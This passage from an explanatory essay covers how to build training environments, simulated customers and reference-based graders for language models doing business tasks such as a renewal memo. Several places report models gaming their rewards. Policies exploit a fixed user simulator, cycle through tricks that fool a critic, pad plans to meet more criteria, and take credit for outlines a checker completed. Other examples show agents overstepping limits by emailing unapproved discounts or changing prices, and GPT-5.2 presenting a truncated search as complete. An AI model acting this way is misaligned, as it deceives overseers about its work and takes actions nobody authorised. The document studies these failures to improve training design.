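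Replay is still an approximation. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a replay simulator with two real deployments. Even with the actual demand fed in, the simulator's figures for total incoming stock were off by an average of 13.2% in one deployment and 11.8% in the other. For single products in single weeks, simulated sales matched real sales closely (R² of 0.92), but simulated orders did not match real orders (R² of 0.24). The simulator's scores are therefore more reliable for a policy across thousands of products than for one order. Its output was still useful for training. A forecasting model trained on simulated data for the deployed policy had lower errors than the same model trained on real data from earlier policies, by 12.5 to 18.7 percentage points in the second deployment.

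Replay requires that the world not react to the agent's decisions, a condition that can hold to different degrees. Madeka points out that one car's route hardly affects traffic, while a fleet's routes may affect it a little. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a retailer's choice of where to store goods changes how orders flow between warehouses, so a model trained on the old flows may fail under a new policy. Prices are even harder to replay, because customers respond to them directly. The renewal memo is mostly about price and its reader is the customer, so replay can supply only the background, such as competitors' published prices. A simulated customer would have to provide the reply.

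### Forecasts, which one outcome can score

Forecasting questions meet the same condition. Suppose a model is asked whether a customer will sign by 30 June, and its four attempts give probabilities of 60%, 80%, 95% and 30%. The customer's decision doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so once it is known, we can use the decision to score all four. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the customer signs, the penalties are 0.16, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.49.

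The 95% forecast did best, though it may have been overconfident. The Brier score deals with this over many questions. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is smallest when p equals q, so in the long run the policy does best by reporting the probability it believes is correct. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce.

The model must not already know the answer or be able to look it up. Old questions are unsuitable if the result appears in the model's training text or in documents it can search, and fresh questions take time to resolve. Training also needs many separate questions, and a hundred questions about one recession are closer to one question than to a hundred. A model that forecasts well may still give poor advice. A company can train a model to predict whether customers will accept the offers it makes,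 but predictions about a 5% offer can't be checked if nobody makes one, and predictions about 10% offers apply to the kind of customer managers chose for them.

### Randomising in live use

The company could also choose at random which customers receive 5% and which receive 10%. The managers' private impressions would then not affect the assignment, and the difference between the two groups' average earnings would be an unbiased estimate of how much more one offer earns than the other. If the company records the probabilities it used, it can reuse the data for later policies through importance weighting. Giving one customer in five the 5% offer would cut the weight in the earlier example from 100 to 5.

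Such an experiment needs many customers, though. For a renewal rate of 80% to stand two standard errors above one of 75%, the company needs about 560 customers in each group. An online shop may have that many in an hour, but a firm whose customers each pay $200,000 a year may never have them. Some customers will also receive an offer that turns out to be worse. This does little harm when the options look equally good beforehand, but then the difference is usually small and takes even more customers to detect. People may also adapt to the experiment. Madeka warns that if a shop randomises its prices every week, customers start gaming them, and their response no longer shows how they would react to a lasting change.

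When a language model is trained from live use, a customer receives one offer, so there is no group of attempts at the same task to supply the baseline that GRPO uses. The trainer has to estimate it from similar cases. Trainers also tend to use signals that arrive quickly. Heidelberg University's post describes translation services that treat copying a translation unchanged as approval and editing it as disapproval. It also reports an experiment in which a reward model trained on ratings of only 800 translations improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. A user can judge a translation immediately, but when an account manager sends a memo unchanged, she shows that she liked it, which is weak evidence about whether the customer will renew.

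### Combining a small experiment with simulation and logs

Because experiments are expensive, researchers try to learn more from each one. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider a company that wants to know which of several language models would serve its users best. Its usage logs are confounded because people choose their own model. For example, someone who likes short summaries may both pick a terse model and rate it highly.

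Their method separates what a model would write from how well that text would do. The company first reruns each model on stored cases, which is the only thing they mean by simulation; nobody simulates the user. It then runs a small experiment that assigns models at random, and uses the results to estimate r(x, m), the average outcome when text m answers case x. The value of model a on case x is then

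q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn from the texts that model a writes for x.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify this value. The logs aren't needed for a valid comparison, though they can make the estimate more precise. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- the experiment really does assign models at random;
- the reruns reproduce what each model would write in use, and those texts fall within the range that the experiment covered;
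- a given text on a given case has the same effect on a given user in the experiment as in ordinary use;
- each model writes once, and nothing about the user affects the text except through the stored input;
- the cases in the experiment resemble those the company cares about.

Requiring each model to write only once excludes negotiation, where the second message depends on the customer's reply, which in turn depends on things that no file records. The condition on range brings back the overlap problem in a milder form. No two memos are identical, so r has to generalise from memos in the experiment to similar ones, and may do so badly for an unusual memo.

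In a test on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis measured regret, which is how far the chosen model falls short of the best one for each article. With only 20 randomised outcomes, regret was 0.0170, and adding 2,000 logged cases reduced it to 0.0128. With 200 randomised outcomes, the logs no longer helped, as regret was 0.0121 without them, slightly lower than with any of the methods that used them. The test is artificial because both the logs and the experiment were resampled from one pool of summaries that a language model had scored. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any real choice with a live randomised trial.

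### Judging by what was knowable

When none of these routes is open, a grader can judge the decision by what the manager could have known instead of by its outcome. In the shop example, ordering nothing would have been best in hindsight, because 100 units turned out to be exactly enough. Nobody could have known that, and a shop that ordered nothing would have been gambling. Madeka and colleagues calculated the reward that a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned and set it at 100. In the test that started from the retailer's actual stock, the best policy they trained earned 76 and a standard textbook rule earned 62. They used the all-knowing policy only for comparison, since penalising a buyer for the remaining 24 points would partly penalise her for not knowing the future.

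For the renewal memo, this means that neither the policy nor the grader sees what happened after the threat. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that telling graders to ignore the outcome isn't enough. The grader checks whether the memo uses the evidence in the file, gives sensible odds and recommends an offer that follows from them. By the account manager's estimates, the 10% discount was worth slightly more than the 25% one, so recommending 10% was reasonable even if the customer then left.

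This approach needs no experiment and scores every attempt on the same day, but somebody has to decide which odds were sensible. If there are enough past outcomes, they can help, for instance by showing how often similar customers accepted an offer of 10%. For offers the company has never made, the grader has only expert opinion. If all the firm's directors wrongly believe that customers dislike small discounts, the grader will mark down every memo that recommends one, and the policy will learn to stop recommending them.

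## How can the context of a job be built into an environment?

The environment must contain the information that was available to the account manager, or a grader can't judge the renewal memo against it. The important facts must also be about as hard to find as they were for her. If the instruction lists them all, the task tests only whether a model can turn a list into a memo, even though compiling the list was most of the job.

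### Building the renewal workspace

The builder first chooses a workflow, a stretch of work with a clear start and a product at the end. For example, "Look after the hospital account" is too vague to grade, while "Recommend an offer to the sales director by noon" is specific enough but still leaves the model to decide what to read.

The builder then creates the workspace, which includes a mailbox, a calendar, a team chat, a folder of contracts, the customer database, support tickets and usage figures. These have to agree with each other, so if the database shows the hospital paying $200,000, the invoices must add up to that amount. The builder also has to remove small traces of what happened after the threat, such as a revenue forecast from the following month that shows a tenth less revenue from the hospital.

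The builder then puts the deciding facts where a professional would have to look for them:

| Deciding fact | Where it is | Likely mistake if the model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Forty other customers are entitled to the lowest price anyone gets | A clause in their contracts | Recommending a discount that costs more than the customer is worth |
| The sales team needs the hospital's name for a larger bid | A thread in the team chat | Giving up the customer too easily |
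| Someone must speak to a customer before offering a discount in writing | An old email from the sales director | Drafting an email that contains an offer |
| The service failed three times in March | Support tickets under the hospital's former name | Offering money to a customer who wants a repair |

If the forty customers also pay about $200,000 each, a 10% discount for the hospital entitles each of them to $20,000 off. Those forty discounts would total $800,000 a year to keep a customer who pays $200,000.

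Models often don't look for the context a task depends on. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, tested an open NVIDIA model on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks. One task was to send statements to clients who owed money, following the company's standard policy. That policy, given in an inbox message, set a minimum balance for sending a statement. The model never opened the inbox, assumed standard practice and sent a statement to a client who owed less than the minimum. Before further training, it opened neither the inbox nor Slack in 74.3% of the tasks.

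The builder can check that a planted fact changes the right answer by removing it. Without the lowest-price clauses, a 10% discount is a reasonable offer. Keeping both versions gives two tasks with the same instruction and customer email, and a model that always recommends 10% will fail one of them.

Most of a real mailbox is irrelevant to any one decision, so the builder adds newsletters, lunch plans and a dispute over another customer's invoice. Some of the added material should conflict. For example, last year's price list might let account managers give discounts of up to 15%, while a January email from the sales director lowers the limit to 10%. A professional can resolve that conflict because the later instruction comes from the person in charge. A conflict that the builder created by accident may leave the task with no right answer.

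The builder also writes rules for the model to follow while it works on the memo. It must not write to the customer before the director approves, change the price in the database or reveal another customer's terms. The tools should still allow these actions, because a model can't learn to follow a rule that the software enforces for it.

Finally, the workspace must be resettable so that each attempt gets its own fresh copy. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If the first attempt emails an offer to the hospital and the second starts with that email in the outbox, they are no longer attempts at the same task.

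### Three ways to fill a workspace

The data company Surge AI built a detailed environment around one workplace, a fictional online seller of computer parts (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*). It contains more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. The researchers added records to make new kinds of task possible, not to make the company bigger. The model plays a support agent and has 23 tools, some for looking things up and others for processing returns or changing tickets. Experts wrote the tasks and their rubrics, and the researchers used 1,000 tasks for training and 150 for testing.

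Corecraft also includes flaws common in real business data, such as conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that return only part of the results without a warning. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returned ten orders, its maximum, and the oldest was from 18 November. The model reported the ten as the full list, though a clerk who knew the limit would probably have searched again.

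*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used AI agents to build many simulated workplaces. A planning agent decides which files, databases and software a workplace needs, and searches the web to keep the plan realistic. Other agents write the files and fill the databases. A review agent then looks for names, figures and dates that don't match, and the system repairs them before any agent writes a task. Local programs imitate outside software, including its error messages, so training doesn't depend on someone else's servers.

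Another agent explores the finished workplace and writes tasks that suit it, with yes-or-no criteria for grading. Code checks details such as database values and file formats, while a model judges open-ended content. Models of varying ability then attempt the tasks. A reviewing agent reads the attempts, loosens criteria that rejected valid work and tightens criteria that accepted incomplete work. Xiaomi obtained thousands of environments this way. However, its description doesn't mention a practising professional taking part in any step. If the planning agent has a wrong idea of how account managers work, the task-writing and reviewing agents may well share it.

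The third pipeline starts from real documents. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 passages of web text and had a model, guided by a US database of occupations, pick out descriptions of work that involves files. The model searched the web for public files that such work would need and opened them to check their relevance. If it couldn't find enough, it dropped the case. For each remaining case, it used the files to write an instruction and a rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 then did each task, and where its work failed a criterion, the system revised either the criterion or the work. This left about 4,000 tasks, averaging 2.5 files each.

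To test whether real files matter, Pan and colleagues rebuilt 1,000 of the tasks with files that a model had invented. Claude averaged 20.4 tool calls per task with the real files and 8.0 with the invented ones, so the invented files were much easier to work with. The benefit for training was less clear. A small model trained to imitate Claude's work on the real-file tasks scored 43.3% on GDPval, and one trained on the invented-file tasks scored 41.4%, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

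Public files would not be enough for the renewal memo. Companies publish annual reports and price lists, but rarely the email in which a sales director explains why she needs to keep a particular hospital. The memo is hard mainly because the answer depends on connections between one company's contracts, tickets and messages, the kind of difficulty Corecraft reproduces best. But experts have to write each of Corecraft's tasks, so extending it to hundreds of other jobs would probably be slow.

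### Grading what the agent leaves behind

In Corecraft, a model judge grades the agent's final response. An agent that issued a wrong refund and then wrote an excellent reply could score well unless a criterion covered the refund. Final-state grading avoids this by checking the workspace after the attempt.

Surge AI's later tool-use tasks work this way. Each rubric contains requirements, which the agent must fulfil, and prohibitions, which list what must not change. A model judge examines the final state of the mail, calendar, files and other services, along with the agent's reply. In the formula that Mehta and Chen give, c is the share of requirements met. An attempt that breaks no prohibition scores R = c. One that changes something it should have left alone, or causes a side effect that nobody requested, scores

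R = 0.25c − 0.25,

which is zero at best and −0.25 at worst. Suppose the renewal task has four requirements and the policy makes four attempts:

| Attempt | c | Score from requirements alone | Advantage | Score with prohibitions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 1 | 1 | +0.19 | 1 | +0.59 |
| Memo that overlooks the larger bid | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.75 | +0.34 |
| Sound memo, but the agent also emailed the hospital a discount | 1 | 1 | +0.19 | 0 | −0.41 |
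| Weak memo, and the agent changed the price in the database | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.125 | −0.53 |

Because the prohibitions count as well as the requirements, the trainer discourages the unauthorised email and reinforces both attempts that kept the rules. If only the requirements counted, it would reinforce the email as strongly as the sound memo.

Under this formula, an agent that does nothing scores 0, the same as one that writes a perfect memo and breaks a rule, and more than one that writes a weak memo and breaks a rule. A model that often breaks rules may therefore learn to do less before it learns to be careful. The judge has to decide what counts as unrequested. Many companies expect an account manager to log every customer contact in the database, and if the rubric doesn't mention this, the judge could penalize an agent for doing it. The final state also doesn't show which files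 an agent read, so catching one that read a colleague's salary review would take a log of the files it opened.

Even a precise check of the final state can differ from the judgment of the people the agent serves. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, compares the final database with the expected one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers and rate the conversations. They rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successes, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as failures or only partial successes. The customers may be wrong in some of these cases, because a customer can be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. But the check also gives a correct refusal the same reward as a completed request, although the two feel very different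 to the customer.

### A customer who answers

No record shows how the hospital would have reacted to a telephone call, but a language model can play the customer and take the call. The builder usually gives the model a role description that the policy can't see. In the renewal case, the role might be a head of purchasing who is angry about the failures in March, has a rival quote of $185,000, and would pay the full price of $200,000 if the company promised a repair by a fixed date. If the policy calls and asks what went wrong, the simulated customer mentions the failures, and renews at full price if the policy then promises the repair. If the policy opens with a 10% discount, the customer accepts and the company gets $180,000.

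The telephone call now has a consequence, but the role description determines that consequence, so it isn't evidence of how the real hospital would respond. If the builder had written that the head of purchasing cares only about price, the call would have achieved nothing. A better design uses many role descriptions, with each motive about as common as it was among past customers. A policy then gets the most reward by finding out which kind of customer it is dealing with. For offers that the company never made, however, the builder will have to guess how common each motive is.

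Simulated colleagues can supply other missing information. A sales director can approve an offer, and an engineer can estimate when the fault will be fixed. They should sometimes reply late or incompletely, as real colleagues do. Otherwise the policy will learn to ask them for things it should have looked up.

Researchers can train a model to simulate users on what real users wrote, rather than prompting it to play a role. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model prompted to act as a person. Another was the same model after further training on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers gave the user's goal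 to each simulator and to the model judges that scored the conversations, but the assistant had to work it out.

In the final test, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the WildChat-trained assistant's advantage over the role-play-trained one was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing and editing, and it had no clear advantage in mathematics or coding. One would expect this pattern if the simulator mainly teaches the assistant how to deal with people.

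### Learning the simulator instead of the customer

The role-playing simulator failed because the assistant trained with it learned to handle only one predictable partner, despite earning high scores in training. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants with the role-playing simulator, the assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With a third simulator, built from other real conversations and new to both assistants, the one trained on role-play scored 73.0 and the other 82.8.

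The same thing could happen with the hospital. Suppose the simulated head of purchasing tends to agree whenever someone apologises and then offers a small concession. Attempts that do this end in a renewal and score well, so the trainer reinforces them. After enough updates, the policy apologises and concedes to everyone. Its scores keep rising, but they don't reveal that real buyers would take the concession and ask for another.

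Researchers often keep the simulator fixed while the policy changes, as *MIMESIS* (2026) does when it trains an agent with GRPO on whole conversations. A fixed simulator makes scores easier to compare over time, but it gives the policy a long time to find the simulator's weaknesses. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the policy changes. Testing the policy with simulators not used in training is an easy way to detect the problem, though it can miss weaknesses that all the simulators share.

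Role-playing models do share some habits. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also gave order numbers and other details early and seldom blamed the agent when things went wrong. This made the work easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

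Better instructions do not reliably make simulated users behave like real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the model to be terse changed the averages, but a trained classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions using what they had learned about real customers. Some behaviour became more realistic, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

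Training on real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the same study, four models trained to imitate people scored lower than most of the general-purpose ones. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The results with WildChat seem to contradict this, perhaps because the tasks were different. An airline customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions about flights, dates and acceptable alternatives, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models were poor at following them. A user who wants help with a blog post has much less to keep track of. The hospital's buyer would need to talk like a real buyer while sticking to a complicated set of private facts, and neither study shows a simulator that does both well.

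The error also depends on who the real customers are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were least representative of people who spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users also made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest tasks look too hard, so a builder can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

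A simulator can also write like a customer and still make poor decisions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who sounds natural but approves broken work or overlooks an important requirement. In the renewal case, the simulated buyer might accept a promise to repair the fault "soon" when a real buyer would demand a date, and the policy would then learn to make vague promises.

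Training a simulated customer on company records can introduce a less obvious error. Suppose a company labels past negotiations by how they ended and trains a simulator to play "a customer who renews". The real customers renewed partly because of what their managers offered, but the simulated one may renew no matter what the policy offers, because the label tells it to. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) calls this look-ahead bias and proves that it can make measurements highly unstable when the new policy behaves differently from the old one. One of its remedies is to label customers only by characteristics that were settled before the conversation began, such as the hospital's anger about the failures in March.

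### Trust, office politics and reputation

The reset that makes attempts comparable also removes their long-term consequences. If the policy bluffs about a price rise and the simulated buyer gives in, the attempt ends with a good score and the system deletes the buyer. A real buyer might discover the bluff in August and remember it at the next renewal, or mention it to the larger hospital chain. An environment could run several consecutive renewals with the same customer, but each attempt would take longer and one score would have to cover many more decisions.

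Office politics is hard to represent because people avoid writing it down. The sales director may want to keep the hospital to help her bid, while the finance director may want to show that the sales director gives away too much. An experienced account manager knows whose objection could stop the offer and whom to speak to before sending the memo. A builder can describe this rivalry to two simulated directors, but neither has a career at stake, and both may be as cooperative as the simulated airline customers.

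The comparisons with people don't cover these relationships either. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended social interaction, and their human customers were also playing a part, with no money or job at risk. A builder can write in the role description that the buyer has distrusted the company since it broke a promise two years ago. But the builder has to make up a number for how much more harm the next broken promise would do, and the policy will learn to bargain as if that number were true.

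## What should a reference solution be used for?

Once the workspace is ready, the builder can ask an experienced account manager to do the task and keep her memo as the reference solution. Suppose she recommends a 10% discount. Her memo is good evidence of what a sound answer looks like, but it doesn't show which other answers would be as good. Another manager might have promised a repair by a fixed date, or called the customer before offering anything.

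*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. Let C be the set of correct outputs for a task and r the reference, which is one member of C. The policy's chance of success is π(C), the total probability it assigns to C. Training the policy to reproduce the reference pushes all of that probability onto r. For the renewal memo, C contains a huge number of texts, with several quite different recommendations among them.

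Suppose the policy makes eight sound attempts at a customer-retention task. Two offer a discount, as the reference does, and the other six recommend a call. A grader that scores resemblance to the reference gives the two a 1 and the six a 0, so their advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. If the grader had recognised all eight as sound, their scores would have been equal and the policy would not have changed, so the entire update comes from the grader's mistake. The penalty for recommending a call also grows as calls become rarer, reaching −0.875 when only one attempt in eight recommends one. Eventually the policy stops recommending calls, even for customers who would stay only if they were called.

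The extent of this damage depends on how the grader uses the reference. Graders range from the strictest, which require the same text, to the loosest, which take only a few requirements from the reference.

### Matching the reference

Exact match works when the answer is a number or a name, though it can still reject a correct answer written differently, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5. For the renewal memo, no attempt will match the reference word for word, so every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. The builder could match only the recommended percentage, but the six sound alternatives would still fail.

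A model judge can instead read the question, the reference and the attempt, and decide whether the two answers agree in meaning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) used a small model of this kind as a baseline. Training with it raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59.8% to 65.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. But model judges also make mistakes about wording. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) shows an example in which both a fixed rule and a trained checking model reject correct answers because of their phrasing.

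Longer answers are harder to grade. *NOVER* (2025) compares several graders on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many fields, using a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 20.7% accuracy. Training the model to imitate the reference answers raised accuracy to 33.5%. Reinforcement learning with a specially trained checker reached only 30.0%, because the policy sometimes outlined the first steps and the checker finished the calculation and gave it credit. A general-purpose judge with lenient instructions accepted vague outlines, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. With strict instructions, the judge gave so few positive scores that training was unstable, and accuracy reached 21.6%.

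Unlike those questions, a renewal memo has no single right answer. If the reference memo recommends a 10% discount and another memo recommends a telephone call, even a judge that compares them flawlessly can establish only that they differ, not which recommendation is better.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference

Some methods do without a judge and use the policy's own probabilities. In VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues propose, the policy reads the question x and writes out its reasoning z. The trainer stops it before it answers, pastes in the reference answer y*, and computes how likely the policy was to write those words next. That probability is the reward:

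R = π(y* | x, z).

Suppose the policy writes the reference answer 30% of the time after a given line of reasoning. Exact match would score that reasoning 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree would score it 0.3 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy. The chance of success is π(C | x, z), a sum over every acceptable answer, while VeriFree's score R includes only the term for y*. The two are equal only if y* is the only acceptable answer. For a mathematics problem, the missing terms may be a few other ways of writing a number, but for a memo they make up nearly the whole sum.

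The trainer uses R in two ways. It makes a line of reasoning more likely if its R is higher than that of the other attempts, and it makes the reference answer more likely after the reasoning, weighted by R. The weighting is meant to keep the model's answers consistent with its reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons its way to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods would train it at full strength to write "6" after that reasoning, which might teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree gives this example little weight because "6" is improbable after reasoning that leads to 7.

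With VeriFree, the same Qwen model reached 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than with the judge. However, Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The likelihood of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it is minute for a long text, and a single unexpected synonym can change it severalfold. Yu and colleagues compare two three-token answers, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ fivefold (0.0063 and 0.0315), but the averages are nearly equal (0.54 and 0.55).

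RLPR therefore uses the average. It also subtracts the score that the reference gets when the policy does no reasoning at all, so that an answer the model could have guessed anyway earns little:

R = mean probability after reasoning − mean probability without reasoning,

with negative values set to zero. Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.1% on four general benchmarks. It had scored 44.9% before training, and it reached 54.7% with rule-based rewards.

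*NOVER* uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and adjusts it for the length of the reasoning:

P = exp(−Σ log π(gᵢ | x, z, g₁ … gᵢ₋₁) / (|g| × N)).

Here g is the reference, |g| is its length in tokens, and N = 1 + log|z| for reasoning of |z| tokens. Because perplexities vary so much between questions, the method ranks the attempts at each question and bases the reward on the rank. It also rewards reasoning that is both better and shorter than other attempts. Without such safeguards, training sometimes produced long, garbled reasoning and sometimes almost none. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with these safeguards averaged 47.3% on seven datasets, compared with 38.9% for imitating the references. It did worse on questions that required analysis than on those that required finding or classifying something.

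All these rewards are based on the assumption that good reasoning makes the reference more likely. In the renewal case, reasoning that takes the service failures in March seriously may lead to recommending a telephone call. "Offer 10%" then becomes less likely and the reward falls, so a sound argument for a different conclusion is scored as a bad one. VeriFree, RLPR and NOVER also base this reward on the reasoning alone, so the memo the policy would have written doesn't affect it. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how likely the reference becomes after the policy's own answer. An answer that makes the same recommendation as the reference in different words can then score well. But a memo recommending a call still scores badly, because it makes a reference memo recommending a discount unlikely.

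Creative writing is a harder test. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tried probability-based rewards on poetry, with experts' poems as references. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored a 7-billion-parameter model's poems 54.0 out of 100 before training and 55.4 after. In *NOVER*, the same kind of reward raised a model's score on story writing from 24.2% to 50.8%. This may be because the stories were social stories for autistic children, which have a set structure, a gentle tone and plain wording, so good ones have a lot in common, while two good poems on the same theme may have almost nothing in common. A renewal memo probably falls between them, because its layout is conventional but its recommendation is unpredictable.

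### Learning to pass for an expert

Cai and colleagues propose a different method, RARO, which replaces the fixed comparison with an opponent. One model plays two roles. As the policy, it answers the question. As the critic, it sees the policy's answer next to an expert's, without labels, and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic scores 1 for a correct choice. The policy's reward is

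- 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's;
- τ, a number between 0 and 1, if the critic declares a tie;
- 0 if the critic identifies the expert.

The trainer improves both roles together, so the critic gets better at spotting imitations as the policy gets better at producing them. Cai and colleagues first had the critic judge one answer at a time, but as the policy approached the experts' level, the critic could only guess and training became unstable. Showing the critic two answers at once and letting it call a tie helped.

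This is less strict than matching one reference, because the critic can identify the policy's work only by how it differs from experts' work in general. Suppose one account manager in five would call the hospital first. If the critic has seen many experts' memos, a recommendation to call doesn't mark a memo as the policy's, so the policy can still recommend calling after training.

On arithmetic puzzles, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% of a model trained with an answer checker and well above the 40.7% from imitating experts' answers. On harder mathematics, it fell further behind the model trained with a checker, scoring 57.5% against 66.2%. On poetry, GPT-5 chose the largest model's poem over the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for imitation. That is the best result here for work without an answer key, although GPT-5 was the only judge and still usually chose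 the expert's poem.

Poetry training was also less stable than training on puzzles and mathematics. The policy's and critic's rewards fluctuated, as did the scores on validation poems, though the general trend was upward. Cai and colleagues report that the critic may favor very different answers at different stages of training and that they can't extract a clear set of standards from it. The policy also learned to cycle through a few tricks that fooled the critic. To counter this, the researchers drew half of the critic's practice cases from a store of all the policy's past answers, so that it kept training on the old tricks.

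Another difficulty is that this method rewards the critic for recognising the experts' answers, whether or not they are better. If a company's managers all open with "Further to our discussion", the critic can use that phrase to recognise their answers, and the policy will learn to write it. The critic can also tell that an answer came from the policy if it contains a better offer than any manager makes.

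### Taking criteria from finished work

A grader can also use the reference to identify what a good answer must contain, then score attempts on those requirements alone. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a model to write plans for solving research problems. Its references are scientific papers, each of which records a problem and one way of solving it.

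In their process, a language model first reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each, it describes the situation the researchers faced before they had the insight and lists 15 criteria that any valid plan must meet. Its instructions exclude trivial details and results that nobody could have predicted. It also writes a reference plan using the paper and the criteria. A second model reduces the 15 criteria to 10, grades the reference plan against them, and keeps the paper's best candidate task. The reference plan therefore helps test the task, but the policy's score doesn't depend on how closely its own plan resembles the reference.

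During training, a frozen copy of the original model grades each plan using criteria that the policy can't see, which makes grading easier than planning. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan follows all seven general guidelines, which rule out problems such as vagueness and obvious flaws. The score is the share of criteria met. Plans became much longer early in training because longer plans tend to touch on more criteria, so the researchers strictly limited the length of the final plan.

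Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. On goals from medical papers and recent preprints, where other language models did the grading, the improvement was between 12% and 22%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging how promising they looked. This is still stronger evidence than the poetry result, because human experts compared the plans.

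Extracted criteria can still require choices specific to the original solution. In one of Goel and colleagues' published examples, the task is to devise a way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. One criterion requires the method to decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. That is reasonable, but a plan that stopped when models no longer did better on a set of test tasks might be just as good, and it would fail this criterion. The research goal includes keeping the documentation accurate and up to date, but it doesn't mention comparing consecutive versions.

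### Tests that reject correct repairs

Software tests have the same weakness, because programmers often write them with a particular fix in mind. A test may call a new function by the name the original programmer happened to choose, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share for the whole benchmark must be smaller if models tend to fail more often on problems with bad tests. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 82 of the 500, or one in six, would have flawed tests. Developers had already screened the benchmark by hand for tests that were too narrow. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and judged about 30% of its tasks broken, though a task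 can be broken without rejecting good work.

If careful screening leaves this many errors in the grading of code, where anyone can run the disputed solution, builders should expect more errors in criteria for memos. An auditor can show that a rejected repair works by running the program, but has no comparable way to show that a grader was wrong to reject a sound recommendation to call the customer.

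### Court judgments as an answer key

Companies, hospitals and courts keep records of millions of decisions, and using these as references costs far less than paying experts to write new ones. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The model reads the facts of a case and can search laws, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. It then predicts the applicable articles of law, the charge and the length of the prison term, and the recorded judgment provides the correct answer for each.

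| | Charge, one defendant | Charge, several defendants | Prison term, one defendant | Prison term, several defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 73.6% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| After training | 79.4% | 84.4% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

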